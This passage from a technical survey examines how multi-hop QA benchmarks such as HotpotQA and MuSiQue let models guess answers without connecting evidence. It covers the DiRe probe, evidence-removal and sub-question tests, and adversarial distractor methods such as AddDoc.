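The control shows that the models lost points because evidence was missing, not because the text was shorter. But they lost few points. On HotpotQA, answers that were correct with the full text stayed correct after 83% of the removals.

Skipping the first hop can't explain a figure that high. Each two-hop bridge question is tested with one hop removed and then the other, and one of those removals takes away the statement of the answer. A reader that always skipped to the last hop would keep its answer when the first hop was removed and lose it when the last hop was removed, so its answers would survive only half the time. The models must often have got the answer some other way. They may have remembered it, or found it elsewhere in the paragraph, since on HotpotQA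 and 2WikiMultiHopQA the team removed only the sentences marked as supporting facts. On comparison questions, they may have guessed between two options.

To separate memory from guessing, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (*Masking in Multi-hop QA*, 2025) first asked models the first sub-question of each MuSiQue question without any text. They then removed the paragraph for that hop from the full question and reported results separately for facts the model had known and facts it hadn't. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on two-hop questions with all the text and without the first hop's paragraph.

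| How the model answered | First fact unknown | First fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| After writing out its reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| After training on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |

Memory helps, because the loss in every row is smaller when the model could recall the missing fact. But there is also a good deal of guessing. The trained model still answered 36% of the two-hop questions correctly without the paragraph when it had also failed to recall the fact. Some of these answers could still come from memory, since a model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall when asked directly. The model depended on the first paragraph much more when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

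The first paragraph hardly mattered in longer chains. On questions whose first fact the trained model could not supply from memory, its score went from 57.7% to 54.4% at three hops and from 56.2% to 57.2% at four. This would be expected if models start partway along the chain.

Glockner and colleagues used fictional news stories, so models could not answer from remembered facts. They offered seven options, including that the question was unanswerable, and removed articles that the answer depended on. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 88% of a sample of multi-hop questions when it had the full evidence. When necessary evidence was missing, it chose the unanswerable option only 25.3% of the time.

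Seven smaller models made different errors depending on which article was missing. When the missing article had stated the answer, most errors came from choosing misleading options. When it had identified the bridge entity, between 69.7% and 90.7% of errors, depending on the model, came from choosing the answer that would have been correct with all the articles. The models had skipped the first hop, even though they could have declined to answer. In some of these cases, they may have relied more on the wording of the options than on the articles, since GPT-4 Turbo did well with no articles.

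### Guessable questions and models that guess

None of these tests shows how a full model arrives at its answers. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* that earlier work had shown that models can cheat, but not how much current models do. Single-paragraph BERT scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA, which proves that a model can reach that score without connecting paragraphs. Another model with the same score might have reasoned through every question it got right, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned or guessed.

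Similar scores on different tests are even weaker evidence. Chen and Durrett's sentence-by-sentence model scored 57.2% on HotpotQA, slightly above the 56.5 F1 of a model that read all the text. They suggested that the full-text model might just be good at reading single sentences. That is possible, but the F1 score measures how well a model finds the answer, while the 57.2% measures how often a model finds a sentence that contains it.

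Removing evidence comes closer, because it tests the same model with and without the hop, but it also changes the model's situation. A model might follow the whole chain when it can and guess only when a link is missing. It could then still answer correctly after the removal, even though it had reasoned correctly the first time. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, which records whether the model's answer stays correct and not whether the model used the hop internally. A failure after removal is easier to interpret. If removing one hop's evidence makes a model fail and removing background text doesn't, the model's success depended on that evidence.

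Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence that guessable training questions produce models that guess. For *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, they made two versions of about 7,000 single-hop SQuAD questions. In the hard version, the passage contained competing answers, such as a second person's name for a "who" question, and the model had to recognise a paraphrase to choose between them. In the easy version, they deleted the sentences with the competing answers, so matching the answer type was enough. They then trained models on different mixtures of the two versions.

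A model's F1 score on hard test questions fell from 69 when it was trained only on hard questions to 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. Its score on easy test questions changed much less. In one example, the passage said that Martin Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. Asked when Luther graduated, the model trained on hard questions answered 1506. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, the model still identified the question as asking for a date but no longer linked graduating with receiving a degree.

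HotpotQA's bridge questions are close to that mixture, since 69 of the 100 that Min and colleagues sorted needed only one hop. Training on such questions does little to teach a model the second hop. This argument applies most directly to models trained on the benchmark itself, as nearly all were in 2019. Current language models are usually tested without such training, so researchers have to check each one separately for guessing.

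## Measuring how much of a model's score comes from disconnected reasoning

In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues designed a test to estimate how much of a model's score comes from guessing, and it works on models of any design. The test, called the DiRe probe, looks for disconnected reasoning, in which a model uses the supporting facts separately and no fact informs the choice or use of another.

In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A model that reasons properly uses the year to connect the two facts. But the text mentions only one country becoming independent, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

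### The probe, step by step

The tester first removes the Cold War fact, runs the model on everything else, and records its answer and confidence. The tester then puts that fact back, removes the fact about India, and runs the model again. The more confident of the two answers counts as the result.

Suppose the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.9 when the Cold War fact is missing, and "Korea" with a confidence of 0.3 when the India fact is missing. The answer with the higher confidence is "India", which is correct, so the model can answer this question by disconnected reasoning. It was never given both facts at once, and comparing two confidence scores doesn't connect them.

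The DiRe probe keeps the more confident answer, which makes it more sensitive than an average over removals, such as the one Tao and colleagues used. If a model always skips the first hop, an average counts only half the removals against it, but the DiRe probe detects the skipping on every question, as long as the model is less confident when the answer is missing from the text.

When a question has more than two supporting facts, the tester divides them into two groups in every possible way, and removes first one group and then the other. The question counts as answerable by disconnected reasoning if any division gives a correct result. The tester has to try every division because a model may skip only part of a chain. On a three-hop question, for example, a model may ignore the first fact but join the second and third. It still answers correctly when only the first fact is missing, but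 fails whenever the second or third is missing, so only the division that separates the first fact from the other two reveals the shortcut.

For k facts there are 2^(k−1) − 1 divisions: one for two facts, three for three facts and seven for four facts. Longer chains therefore give a model more chances to be right by luck, so DiRe scores for chains of different lengths are not directly comparable.

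### Scores for models and scores for datasets

Trivedi and colleagues train a model on the ordinary dataset, then compare its score on each original question with its score on the probe. They attribute the lower of the two scores to disconnected reasoning. If the model gets an F1 of 1 on the original question and 0.67 on the probe, 0.67 counts as disconnected and the remaining 0.33 as joined. They use the lower score because a model can do better on the probe by luck, and disconnected reasoning can't account for more than the model scored on the original question.

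A dataset's DiRe score measures how guessable the dataset is. It is the score of a strong model trained on the reduced texts themselves, so that the model can learn whatever works without joining the facts.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. When each gold paragraph was treated as one fact, only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. The other 54.4 points, about three-quarters of the score, could have come from disconnected reasoning. A rebuilt version of the baseline model from the original HotpotQA paper scored 60.2 F1 and got roughly the same number of points from combining facts, so almost all of XLNet's improvement of nearly 12 points came from better disconnected reasoning.

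As a check, they trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot join facts. It scored 67.4 F1, and the probe correctly attributed nearly all of that to disconnected reasoning. The full XLNet scored only 4.5 points higher, which suggests that many of the questions that contributed to the 17.5 points could also be answered without joining facts, even if XLNet did join them.

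HotpotQA's DiRe score for answers was 59.8, measured with the full XLNet trained on the reduced texts. That must be too low, because the single-paragraph version of XLNet scored higher on the same probe. A dataset's DiRe score depends on the model used, so dataset builders should try more than one model and report the highest score.

HotpotQA also requires systems to identify the paragraphs and sentences that support their answer, but a correct list of supporting facts is weak evidence that a model connected them. The probe combines the supporting facts that the model selects in its two runs. XLNet reached 91.2 F1 on paragraphs and 75.7 on sentences, although it never received both gold paragraphs at once.

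### Unfamiliar texts and remembered facts

A model trained on complete texts may do badly on incomplete ones because it has never seen any. Its failures would then be mistaken for evidence of joined reasoning, and the probe would underestimate how much it guesses. To address this, Trivedi and colleagues also ran the probe after briefly training the model on 1% or 5% of the reduced texts, which was enough to get it used to them without changing its approach much. The results barely differed from those without extra training, and the figure of 17.5 is an average over all three settings (no extra training, 1% and 5%).

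Conversely, the probe can overestimate disconnected reasoning when a model remembers a fact that the tester removed. For example, a model that already knows when the Cold War started can connect that year to India's independence without being given the date. The probe counts its answer as disconnected even though the model reasoned correctly. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the model.

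The problem is worse for large language models. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the supplied text was enough to answer each question from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third dataset. When it was not, leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Memory can't explain all of these correct answers, because some remained after the team removed the questions that a model could answer with no text.

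Those percentages depend on the judge, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a separate test set. It classed the text as insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, although each question is supposed to come with all the evidence needed to answer it. Some of these questions do lack evidence. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) cites a MuSiQue question about the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. One paragraph names the author, Mark Shand, and another describes the answer, Clio Goldsmith, but neither mentions the marriage. A model can only remember the answer or guess it, so no probe can show whether it would have combined the facts.

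Like other removal tests, the probe can't show how a model reasoned when it had all the facts. The 54.4 points are the part of XLNet's score that it could reproduce by disconnected reasoning, but it may have originally reached some of those answers by combining facts.

### The probe on later models

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) ran a simpler version of this test on Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta that had not been trained specifically on HotpotQA. They removed only the paragraph with the bridging information. The model scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 of these reduced examples and 68.7 on 4,174 original ones.

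The model clearly answered many questions without the first hop, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The two sets differ in size, so this isn't a question-by-question comparison. In the same paper, the model scored much lower on other samples of complete HotpotQA questions, with 50.8 F1 on one and 42.7 on another. Compared with those scores, the missing paragraph would have made little or no difference. A tester should run the same questions with and without the paragraph. If the model gives no usable confidence score, counting every question it gets right from either reduced text gives an upper limit for the DiRe result.

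Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, used a stricter variant of the probe as a filter. They started with 1,000 HotpotQA questions and MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions, and discarded any that their models could answer with at least one gold document missing. Only 1,312 questions, or 38%, remained. The filter also discards questions that models answer from memory, and the team supplied no distractors, so when one of two documents was missing, the models had only one document to pick an answer from. Both factors make the questions look more guessable than they would be in their usual setting. Even so, a benchmark builder who wants questions that current models can't answer from partial evidence will probably have to discard a large share of the candidates.

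*FactCG* (2025) extends the idea to models that check whether a document supports a claim. It takes claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and deletes sentences so that no complete set of evidence remains. A model that had connected the sentences should now reject the claim. After the deletion, each model rejected between 18% and 54% of the claims it had correctly accepted before.

The highest figure is hard to interpret because the model that produced it accepted only about 45% of the supported claims before any deletion, going by the paper's two scores. The other six models accepted 70% or more. A model that readily rejects claims will also reject more of them after a deletion, whether or not it detects the missing sentence. The highest figure among the other six was 46%.

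### Giving credit only if the model notices a missing fact

A model that uses each fact separately behaves the same way whether or not the other fact is present. Trivedi and colleagues used this to make HotpotQA harder to guess. Their sufficiency transform replaces each question with three versions, one with both gold paragraphs and two that each lack a different one. They also remove a distractor from the complete version, so that all three have nine paragraphs and the model can't identify the complete one by its length. The model has to classify each text as sufficient or insufficient and answer the complete version. It gets no credit unless all three classifications are right, so a model that labels every text sufficient scores zero.

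The transform cut the DiRe score for answers from 59.8 to 40.7. The single-paragraph XLNet's score fell by a similar amount, from 67.4 to 44.1. The questions are as easy to guess as before, but a correct guess often no longer earns credit.

Much of the benchmark remains guessable because a model can also judge sufficiency through disconnected reasoning. It can check whether some paragraph dates the start of the Cold War, and separately whether some paragraph mentions a country becoming independent. If it finds both, it calls the text sufficient without comparing the years. A distractor about another country's independence would make the second check unreliable. On a measure that combines answers and supporting sentences, the transform alone reduced the DiRe score to 36, compared with 47 for the distractors that Jiang and Bansal added to HotpotQA. Using both reduced it to 33.

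Factors unrelated to reasoning might also lower scores on the transformed dataset. For example, a model must now get three things right instead of one. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each, and required correct answers on all three. Scores hardly changed, so having to get three things right does not by itself explain the drop on the transformed dataset.

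Another possible reason for the drop in score is that the "insufficient" versions are sometimes sufficient, because a distractor can replace the missing paragraph. Crowd workers checked 115 cases, each with one randomly chosen distractor, and found such a replacement in two. From this rate, the team estimated that a perfect reader would lose about 6 points of exact match, well below the roughly 18-point drop they observed.

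That estimate applies to naming the supporting paragraphs, where a reader faced with a replacement might already have chosen the wrong one in the original task. For answers, the expected loss is about twice as large. If each distractor has a 1.7% chance of being a replacement, about 13% of questions have at least one among their eight distractors. A perfect reader would answer all of these questions correctly in the original dataset but fail them after the transform. Two cases are too few for a firm figure, but faulty labels could account for a substantial part of the drop in answer scores.

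The transform needs 2^k − 1 versions of a question with k facts, so a four-hop question already needs 15. MuSiQue later applied the same idea in its unanswerable questions. Such questions are still hard for large language models, since Joren and colleagues found that models given insufficient text answered wrongly more often than they declined to answer.

### Asking the sub-questions

Tang and colleagues leave the text intact and check whether a model that correctly answers a multi-hop question can also answer its sub-questions. They define the failure rate as the share of correctly answered multi-hop questions for which the model gets at least one sub-question wrong. This rate was between 49.8% and 60.4% for the three systems they tested on HotpotQA.

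Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on the same 1,000 questions and their sub-questions, and found a failure rate of just over 20%. They contrast this with a rate close to 50% for the older systems, which were trained on HotpotQA. But they counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.5, while the 50% figure is based on exact matches. The table uses the lenient scores from both papers, with percentages calculated from their counts.

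| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a failed sub-question | 49 | 38 | 39 | 21 |
| Whole question right, among cases with a failed sub-question | 58 | 61 | 48 | 32 |

The second row is the better comparison, because a model that fails fewer sub-questions has a lower failure rate even if it guesses just as often. Llama-2's figure is still lower in that row, so it probably relied less on shortcuts than the trained systems.

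It was also much worse at combining facts. On 25% of all questions, it answered both sub-questions correctly but got the whole question wrong, compared with 4% to 5% for the trained systems. A low failure rate therefore doesn't prove good multi-hop reasoning, and testers should report both kinds of error.

A failed sub-question doesn't always mean that the model took a shortcut. By exact match, the three older systems failed only the second sub-question in 11% to 17% of the full questions they answered correctly, which skipping the first hop wouldn't explain. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and already names the bridge entity, so it should be easier. The systems may have failed it because its form was unfamiliar.

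Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case of this in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*. They trained a model on 2WikiMultiHopQA to give both the answer and the facts in the reasoning chain, for instance that the father of Charles of Valois was Philip III of France. They then tested it on sub-questions, such as who Charles's father was, and on comparison questions with the comparison reversed. Even when the model listed the facts correctly, it answered the new question correctly only 37.5% of the time.

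Sub-questions can also be ambiguous on their own. *Operadic consistency* (2026), which compares models' direct answers with their step-by-step answers, describes a question about the birthplace of a man called Eutychides, to which the right answer is "Greek mythology". The model answered this correctly and also named the right birthplace, Sicyon. But the second sub-question could be read as asking where Sicyon is, and the model replied with the region, "Corinthia", so the comparison flagged its correct direct answer as a reasoning failure.

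### Failed sub-questions in newer models

Schnitzler and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered correctly but failed a sub-question on 28.7% of all 150 two-hop questions, compared with 19.3% for Llama-3-70B and 10.7% for Llama-2. The stronger models therefore seem to take more shortcuts. However, the study required an exact match, so a correct answer worded differently counted as a failure.

The wording of a model's answers can greatly affect its score on a sub-question test. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave models the correct sub-questions for each MuSiQue question and scored their answers. GPT-5 got only 46.8 F1, against 69.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was nearly as good at identifying the paragraphs that held the evidence (85.3 F1 against 88.2). GPT-5 probably found many of the right facts but worded them differently from the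 reference answers. A sub-question test of such a model needs a more flexible way of judging answers, or it will count differently worded correct answers as evidence of shortcuts.

Meng and colleagues provide a rough measure of how often the test gives a false alarm. They ran it on Google's Gemma-3-27B, using only HotpotQA questions that had passed their filter, meaning the model had failed each one when a document was missing. With everything in English, the model still failed at least one sub-question in 12% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly (only the first in 7%, only the second in 2% and both in 3%). The earlier failures suggest that the model was not skipping a document, so most of that 12% is likely to be error in the test. If the error rate is similar for Llama-2, it could account for more than half of that model's 21%.

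The failures were more common when the documents were in a different language from the question. For 33% of the questions in Chinese that the model answered correctly, it failed only the first sub-question. Meng and colleagues then deleted words from the documents and measured how much each deletion lowered the probability of the correct answer. For questions in English, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect even when the model had failed the sub-question about it. Its share was usually larger in those cases than when the model had answered both sub-questions. The model was evidently using the document to reach its answer, even though it couldn't state the fact the document supplied.

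## Choosing or writing distractors that compete with the answer

Benchmark builders can replace weak distractors with paragraphs that compete with the answer, without adding any text. Judging by the sample that Min and colleagues sorted, this could help up to 35% of HotpotQA's bridge questions. The replacements can be real paragraphs found by a better search, or newly written ones. Researchers tried both in 2019, and both cut models' scores sharply. Models recovered much of the loss after training on the new distractors, so the initial drop is a poor measure of how much the replacements achieved.

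### Selecting the most tempting paragraphs

Min and colleagues used single-paragraph BERT, the model that had exposed HotpotQA's weakness, to look for better distractors. For each question they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs by TF-IDF, a method similar to HotpotQA's, and ran the model on each one. They kept the eight with the lowest "absent" scores, meaning those rated most likely to contain the answer. These overlapped with the original distractors by only about 10%. In a stricter version, they first narrowed the 50 candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person.

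They then selected distractors for the training questions in the same way and trained the model again. The table gives F1 scores.

| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on selected distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Selected | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Selected, with matching types | 40.7 | 58.4 |

Retraining recovered about two-thirds of the loss in both cases, leaving a drop of 7 points without matching types and 9 with them. Single-paragraph BERT can't have done this by learning to do both hops, so it must have found other ways to pick the answer out of one paragraph. Min and colleagues didn't retrain a model that reads all the paragraphs together, so we don't know whether such a model would have lost as much.

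The top row of the table shows that the retrained model did about as well on the original distractors, which were new to it, as on the selected ones. But the model trained on the originals did badly on the selected ones. About eight of its 67 points therefore seem to have come from habits that worked only with the original distractors. The other 59 or so didn't depend on which set was used, so selection hardly reduced them.

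One likely reason is that few of the candidate paragraphs contain a competing answer. If a search for the bonobo question returns paragraphs about nature reserves, choosing the most tempting ones achieves little, even with 50 candidates instead of eight. Min and colleagues also suspect that TF-IDF retrieval is part of the problem. A benchmark builder could instead search with the last sub-question, leaving out the bridge entity's name, because a competing answer has to fit that part of the question.

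### Why a drop before retraining proves little

*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019), which introduced DecompRC, includes a control for this experiment. It replaced HotpotQA's distractors with eight others found by the same TF-IDF method, without selecting for misleading ones. Single-paragraph BERT fell from 67.1 F1 to 44.7, slightly below its score on the distractors selected to mislead it. The new distractors should, if anything, have been weaker than the originals, because HotpotQA already used the best matches. The 20-point drop on the selected distractors may therefore have had little to do with how misleading they were.

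Models that had never trained on HotpotQA's harder questions were much less sensitive to the change. A version of BERT trained only on SQuAD and HotpotQA's easy questions fell from 56.3 to 49.6, so it overtook the version trained on all of HotpotQA. DecompRC, which splits a question into sub-questions, lost only 3.4 points when its training data was similarly limited. The paper concludes that these models lost less because they hadn't learned to exploit peculiarities of HotpotQA's data.

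A drop before retraining thus shows that the texts have changed in some way that affects the model. To find out whether the dataset has become less guessable, the builder has to retrain a limited model, one that can't do both hops, on the new texts and see how much of the drop remains. If this model recovers, it has found another shortcut, whereas a model that can do both hops may have recovered by learning to reason.

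*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a general version of the retraining test. They train a model further on a small sample of a harder dataset, then test it on both the old and the new data. If its score on the new data rises to match its old score, and the old score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the new data has exposed a weakness in the model. If the old score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for example because only one contains a particular cue.

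A model that catches up may not have learned the intended skill. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets tested numerical reasoning by asking whether a statement about quantities followed from another sentence. A model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its score on the original data fell substantially. They found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of the questions correctly. More than a third of the statements contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label.

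### Writing a competing paragraph with AddDoc

Writing a distractor avoids having to find one. Jiang and Bansal built a program called AddDoc that makes a competing paragraph from the gold paragraph that contains the answer. In one of their examples, the reader has to name the city where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer, a company he worked for as a software engineer, has its headquarters. One gold paragraph identifies the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer by looking for that word and ignoring Warrier.

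AddDoc changes the text in four steps:

1. It copies the Tata Consultancy Services paragraph.
2. It replaces "Mumbai" in the copy with "Delhi". To find a substitute, it looks through the ten words whose usage in a large body of text is most similar. If none is suitable, it takes a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset. In a longer answer it changes a single word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
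3. It replaces the company's name with the title of a random Wikipedia article, here "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy mentions the title of the other gold paragraph, it replaces that too.
4. It adds another paragraph from the dataset that contains the words "Valencia Street Circuit".

The third step keeps the question answerable. After the second step, the copy states that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Delhi, which would give the question two answers. The third step renames the company, so the copy describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited. Nothing connects that company to Warrier, and only a reader who skipped the first hop would find Delhi plausible.

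The fourth step stops a model from ruling out the copy just because its title appears nowhere else. Jiang and Bansal found no sign that their models used this shortcut, because models trained without the extra paragraphs did equally well on texts that included them. They kept the step in case later models used it.

Each paragraph that AddDoc adds replaces an original distractor. The main version makes four altered copies of each gold paragraph that contains the answer and adds a title-balancing paragraph for each copy, which would normally fill all eight distractor places. AddDoc therefore changes the entire set of distractors, and in the DecompRC control, that kind of change alone lowered single-paragraph BERT's score by 22 points.

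This method can't fix some questions. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single paragraph about *The Babadook* states that it was her first film as director and names its producers. A copy of that paragraph with a different title and different producers would contradict the original by claiming that another film was Kent's debut. If the copy named another director instead, a reader could rule it out by looking for Kent's name. Jiang and Bansal also left comparison questions, about a fifth of the development set, unchanged.

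### Scores before and after training on AddDoc

Jiang and Bansal tested a one-hop model, which was a version of HotpotQA's original baseline, and a two-hop model. The two-hop model processes the question twice, attending to a different part each time, and learns to name the bridge entity after the first pass. They trained each model with and without the extra task of marking the supporting sentences. For adversarial training, they added 40% of the altered examples to the ordinary training set. They report exact-match scores.

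| Model | Ordinary training, original test | Ordinary training, AddDoc test | Adversarial training, original test | Adversarial training, AddDoc test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| One-hop, marks supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop, marks supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

After adversarial training, the one-hop model regained 11 of the almost 16 points it had lost on AddDoc, and the two-hop model regained 6 of 13. The two models that also marked supporting sentences ended slightly above their original scores.

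All four models, even the one-hop model, have access to all the paragraphs at once, so their recovery could reflect better reasoning. Jiang and Bansal argue that marking supporting sentences helps because the model has to find the evidence for the first hop as well as the answer. This fits the one-hop model, which did 7 points better on AddDoc with the marking task even before training on altered paragraphs. But the two-hop model did slightly worse with the task until it had trained on them.

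Later results with a stronger model suggest that much of the drop before retraining came simply from changing the distractors. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on HotpotQA's original texts, on the AddDoc texts and on the ordinary replacement distractors from the DecompRC paper. None of the paper's models had trained on either set of new distractors. The table gives F1 scores.

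| Model | Original | AddDoc | Ordinary replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa trained on single-hop questions | 66.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa given sub-questions and their answers | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

The model in the first row lost 12 points on AddDoc, but it also lost 10 on replacements that weren't designed to mislead it. The model trained on single-hop questions lost only 3 points on AddDoc and almost nothing on the replacements.

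In the last row, a separate model first answered simpler questions and supplied the sentences containing its answers. These sentences added 3 points on the original texts, 11 on AddDoc and 10 on the ordinary replacements. Information from other paragraphs was evidently more useful when the distractors were unfamiliar, but AddDoc made it barely more useful than ordinary retrieval did.

Like single-paragraph BERT, the RoBERTa in the first row processes each paragraph separately and compares only the scores. Its 77.0 F1 is ten points above BERT's, so a model with this limitation could get more of HotpotQA right than the 2019 tests had shown. A dataset builder who tests new distractors with an older model of this kind may likewise underestimate how guessable the dataset still is.

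### Learning to spot artificial text

Adversarial training might teach a model to recognise program-written distractors instead of reading more carefully. This happened with AddSent, an earlier program for single-hop questions. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used it to add a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, it added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

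A model trained on the original passages scored 34.8 F1 on these examples, and one also trained on similar added sentences scored 70.4, close to its 75.1 on ordinary passages. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model's score dropped to 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the few names that AddSent reused.

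*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) solved much of this problem by putting the added sentence in a random position and drawing false answers from the whole training set. When the position and false answers changed at test time, a stronger model scored 46.9 F1 if both had been fixed in training and 77.1 if both had been varied. Position was the more important cue, since the model still scored 73.7 when training varied the position but used a fixed set of false answers.

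Jiang and Bansal followed this advice and inserted their altered paragraphs at random. Moving them to the front made almost no difference to any of the four retrained models, so these models weren't relying on position. They also examined the one-hop model's remaining errors on questions it got right with the original distractors. In 95.4% of these errors, its answer still included text from an altered paragraph, so it had clearly not learned to recognise all such paragraphs.

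AddDoc still leaves other cues, because its paragraphs are near copies of a gold paragraph with titles that often don't fit, such as the name of a racing circuit for an information technology company. A model could learn to reject paragraphs with mismatched titles and so find the right headquarters without working out where Warrier worked. A test made by the same program would not reveal this. A better test would use competing paragraphs from another source, such as real ones about other companies.

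*Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewrites one hop of the question as a false statement and inserts it in every paragraph. For a question about an island 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital, it adds a sentence placing "the island of Guangzhou" southwest of the capital. The exact-match score of HotpotQA's baseline model fell from 42.5 on the original test to 29.9 on the altered one. When trained only on altered examples, the model scored 49.0 on the altered test, higher than its earlier 42.5 on the original, and 41.0 on the original test.

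The inserted false statements had probably become a clue, since they can't make a question easier to reason about. A sentence that appears in every paragraph is easy to recognise, and it also repeats much of the question. Ding and colleagues warn that models can overfit to the altered data in this way. DFGN, a stronger model, didn't show the same effect. Its score fell from 55.9 to 25.6 and recovered only to 44.0.

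Ding and colleagues also compared how far each method lowered DFGN's score on bridge questions before any retraining. AddSent looked much stronger, lowering the score to 20.1 exact match, compared with 38.9 for AddDoc. On SQuAD, however, training a model on similar examples was enough to undo most of AddSent's effect.

### AddDoc compared with the sufficiency transform

The DiRe scores that Trivedi and colleagues reported for AddDoc come closest to testing whether its distractors prevent shortcut guessing. XLNet could learn any cue in AddDoc's paragraphs, but it never received both gold paragraphs together. It still reached 47 F1 on answers and supporting sentences combined, compared with 36 under the sufficiency transform and 33 when both methods were used.

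Measured by exact match, AddDoc had little effect on DiRe scores, while the transform still greatly lowered them. Most of the guessing therefore remained after a model had trained on AddDoc's altered paragraphs. Some of the recovery in Jiang and Bansal's experiment probably also came from shortcuts, though XLNet was a much stronger model than theirs.

The 11-point gap between the two methods overstates the advantage of the transform. On the transformed dataset, the probe also requires XLNet to distinguish a text with one gold paragraph from a text with neither, and XLNet gets no credit for a question if it gets any of these labels wrong. Some of the lower score must come from this stricter marking, which AddDoc doesn't use.

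The transform works on any dataset that marks its supporting facts, including comparison questions, but it protects the benchmark only if everyone uses its scoring rule. AddDoc changes the texts, so it works with ordinary scoring. As Ding and colleagues point out, though, it requires knowing the gold paragraphs, and the bridge entity must be the title of one of them. A builder can use both, but adding AddDoc to the transform lowered the DiRe score by only three more points.

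### Newer ways to find and write competitors

Language models have made it easier to measure how tempting a paragraph is. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question with one irrelevant passage and tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model doesn't decline:

distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines | question, passage).

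This is close to the "absent" score that Min and colleagues used, but the model needs no special training. The scores correlate strongly across models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, so a benchmark builder can use one model to select passages that will often distract others too.

Amiraz and colleagues also adapted the search. Modern search systems represent texts as vectors, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The researchers subtracted the answer's vector from the question's, so that the search would tend to return passages related to the question but not to its answer. They had a language model write further passages, including some that mention a wrong answer only as a possibility or deny it. For a fair share of questions, the most distracting passage from all the methods combined was much more distracting than the most distracting one from any single method.

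Passages that hedge or deny a wrong answer seem less suitable for a multi-hop benchmark, because a reader can reject them from their wording without doing the first hop. A plain statement about a different company can't be rejected this way. The experiments used single-hop questions and were designed to train better models. Training on the harder passages improved accuracy by up to 7.5%, which helps developers but also shows that models can learn to resist such distractors.

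*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A large language model writes passages that share entities, relations or answer types with the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The procedure discards any passage that contains the right answer or makes the question ambiguous. These passages are also used for training, so they show how a benchmark builder might write distractors, but not how well those distractors would work in a benchmark.

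If the amount of text is fixed, the builder also has to decide how much of it should compete with the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled a text of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with passages that resembled the question and random or meaningless filler, and varied the share of each. On HotpotQA and three other datasets, accuracy usually fell fastest as the share of related passages rose from zero to 10%, with 58% of the total loss occurring in that range in one case.

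Gao and colleagues explain this by how a model divides its attention. Leaving out the effect of the question and instructions, the share that goes to the gold passage is roughly

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb),

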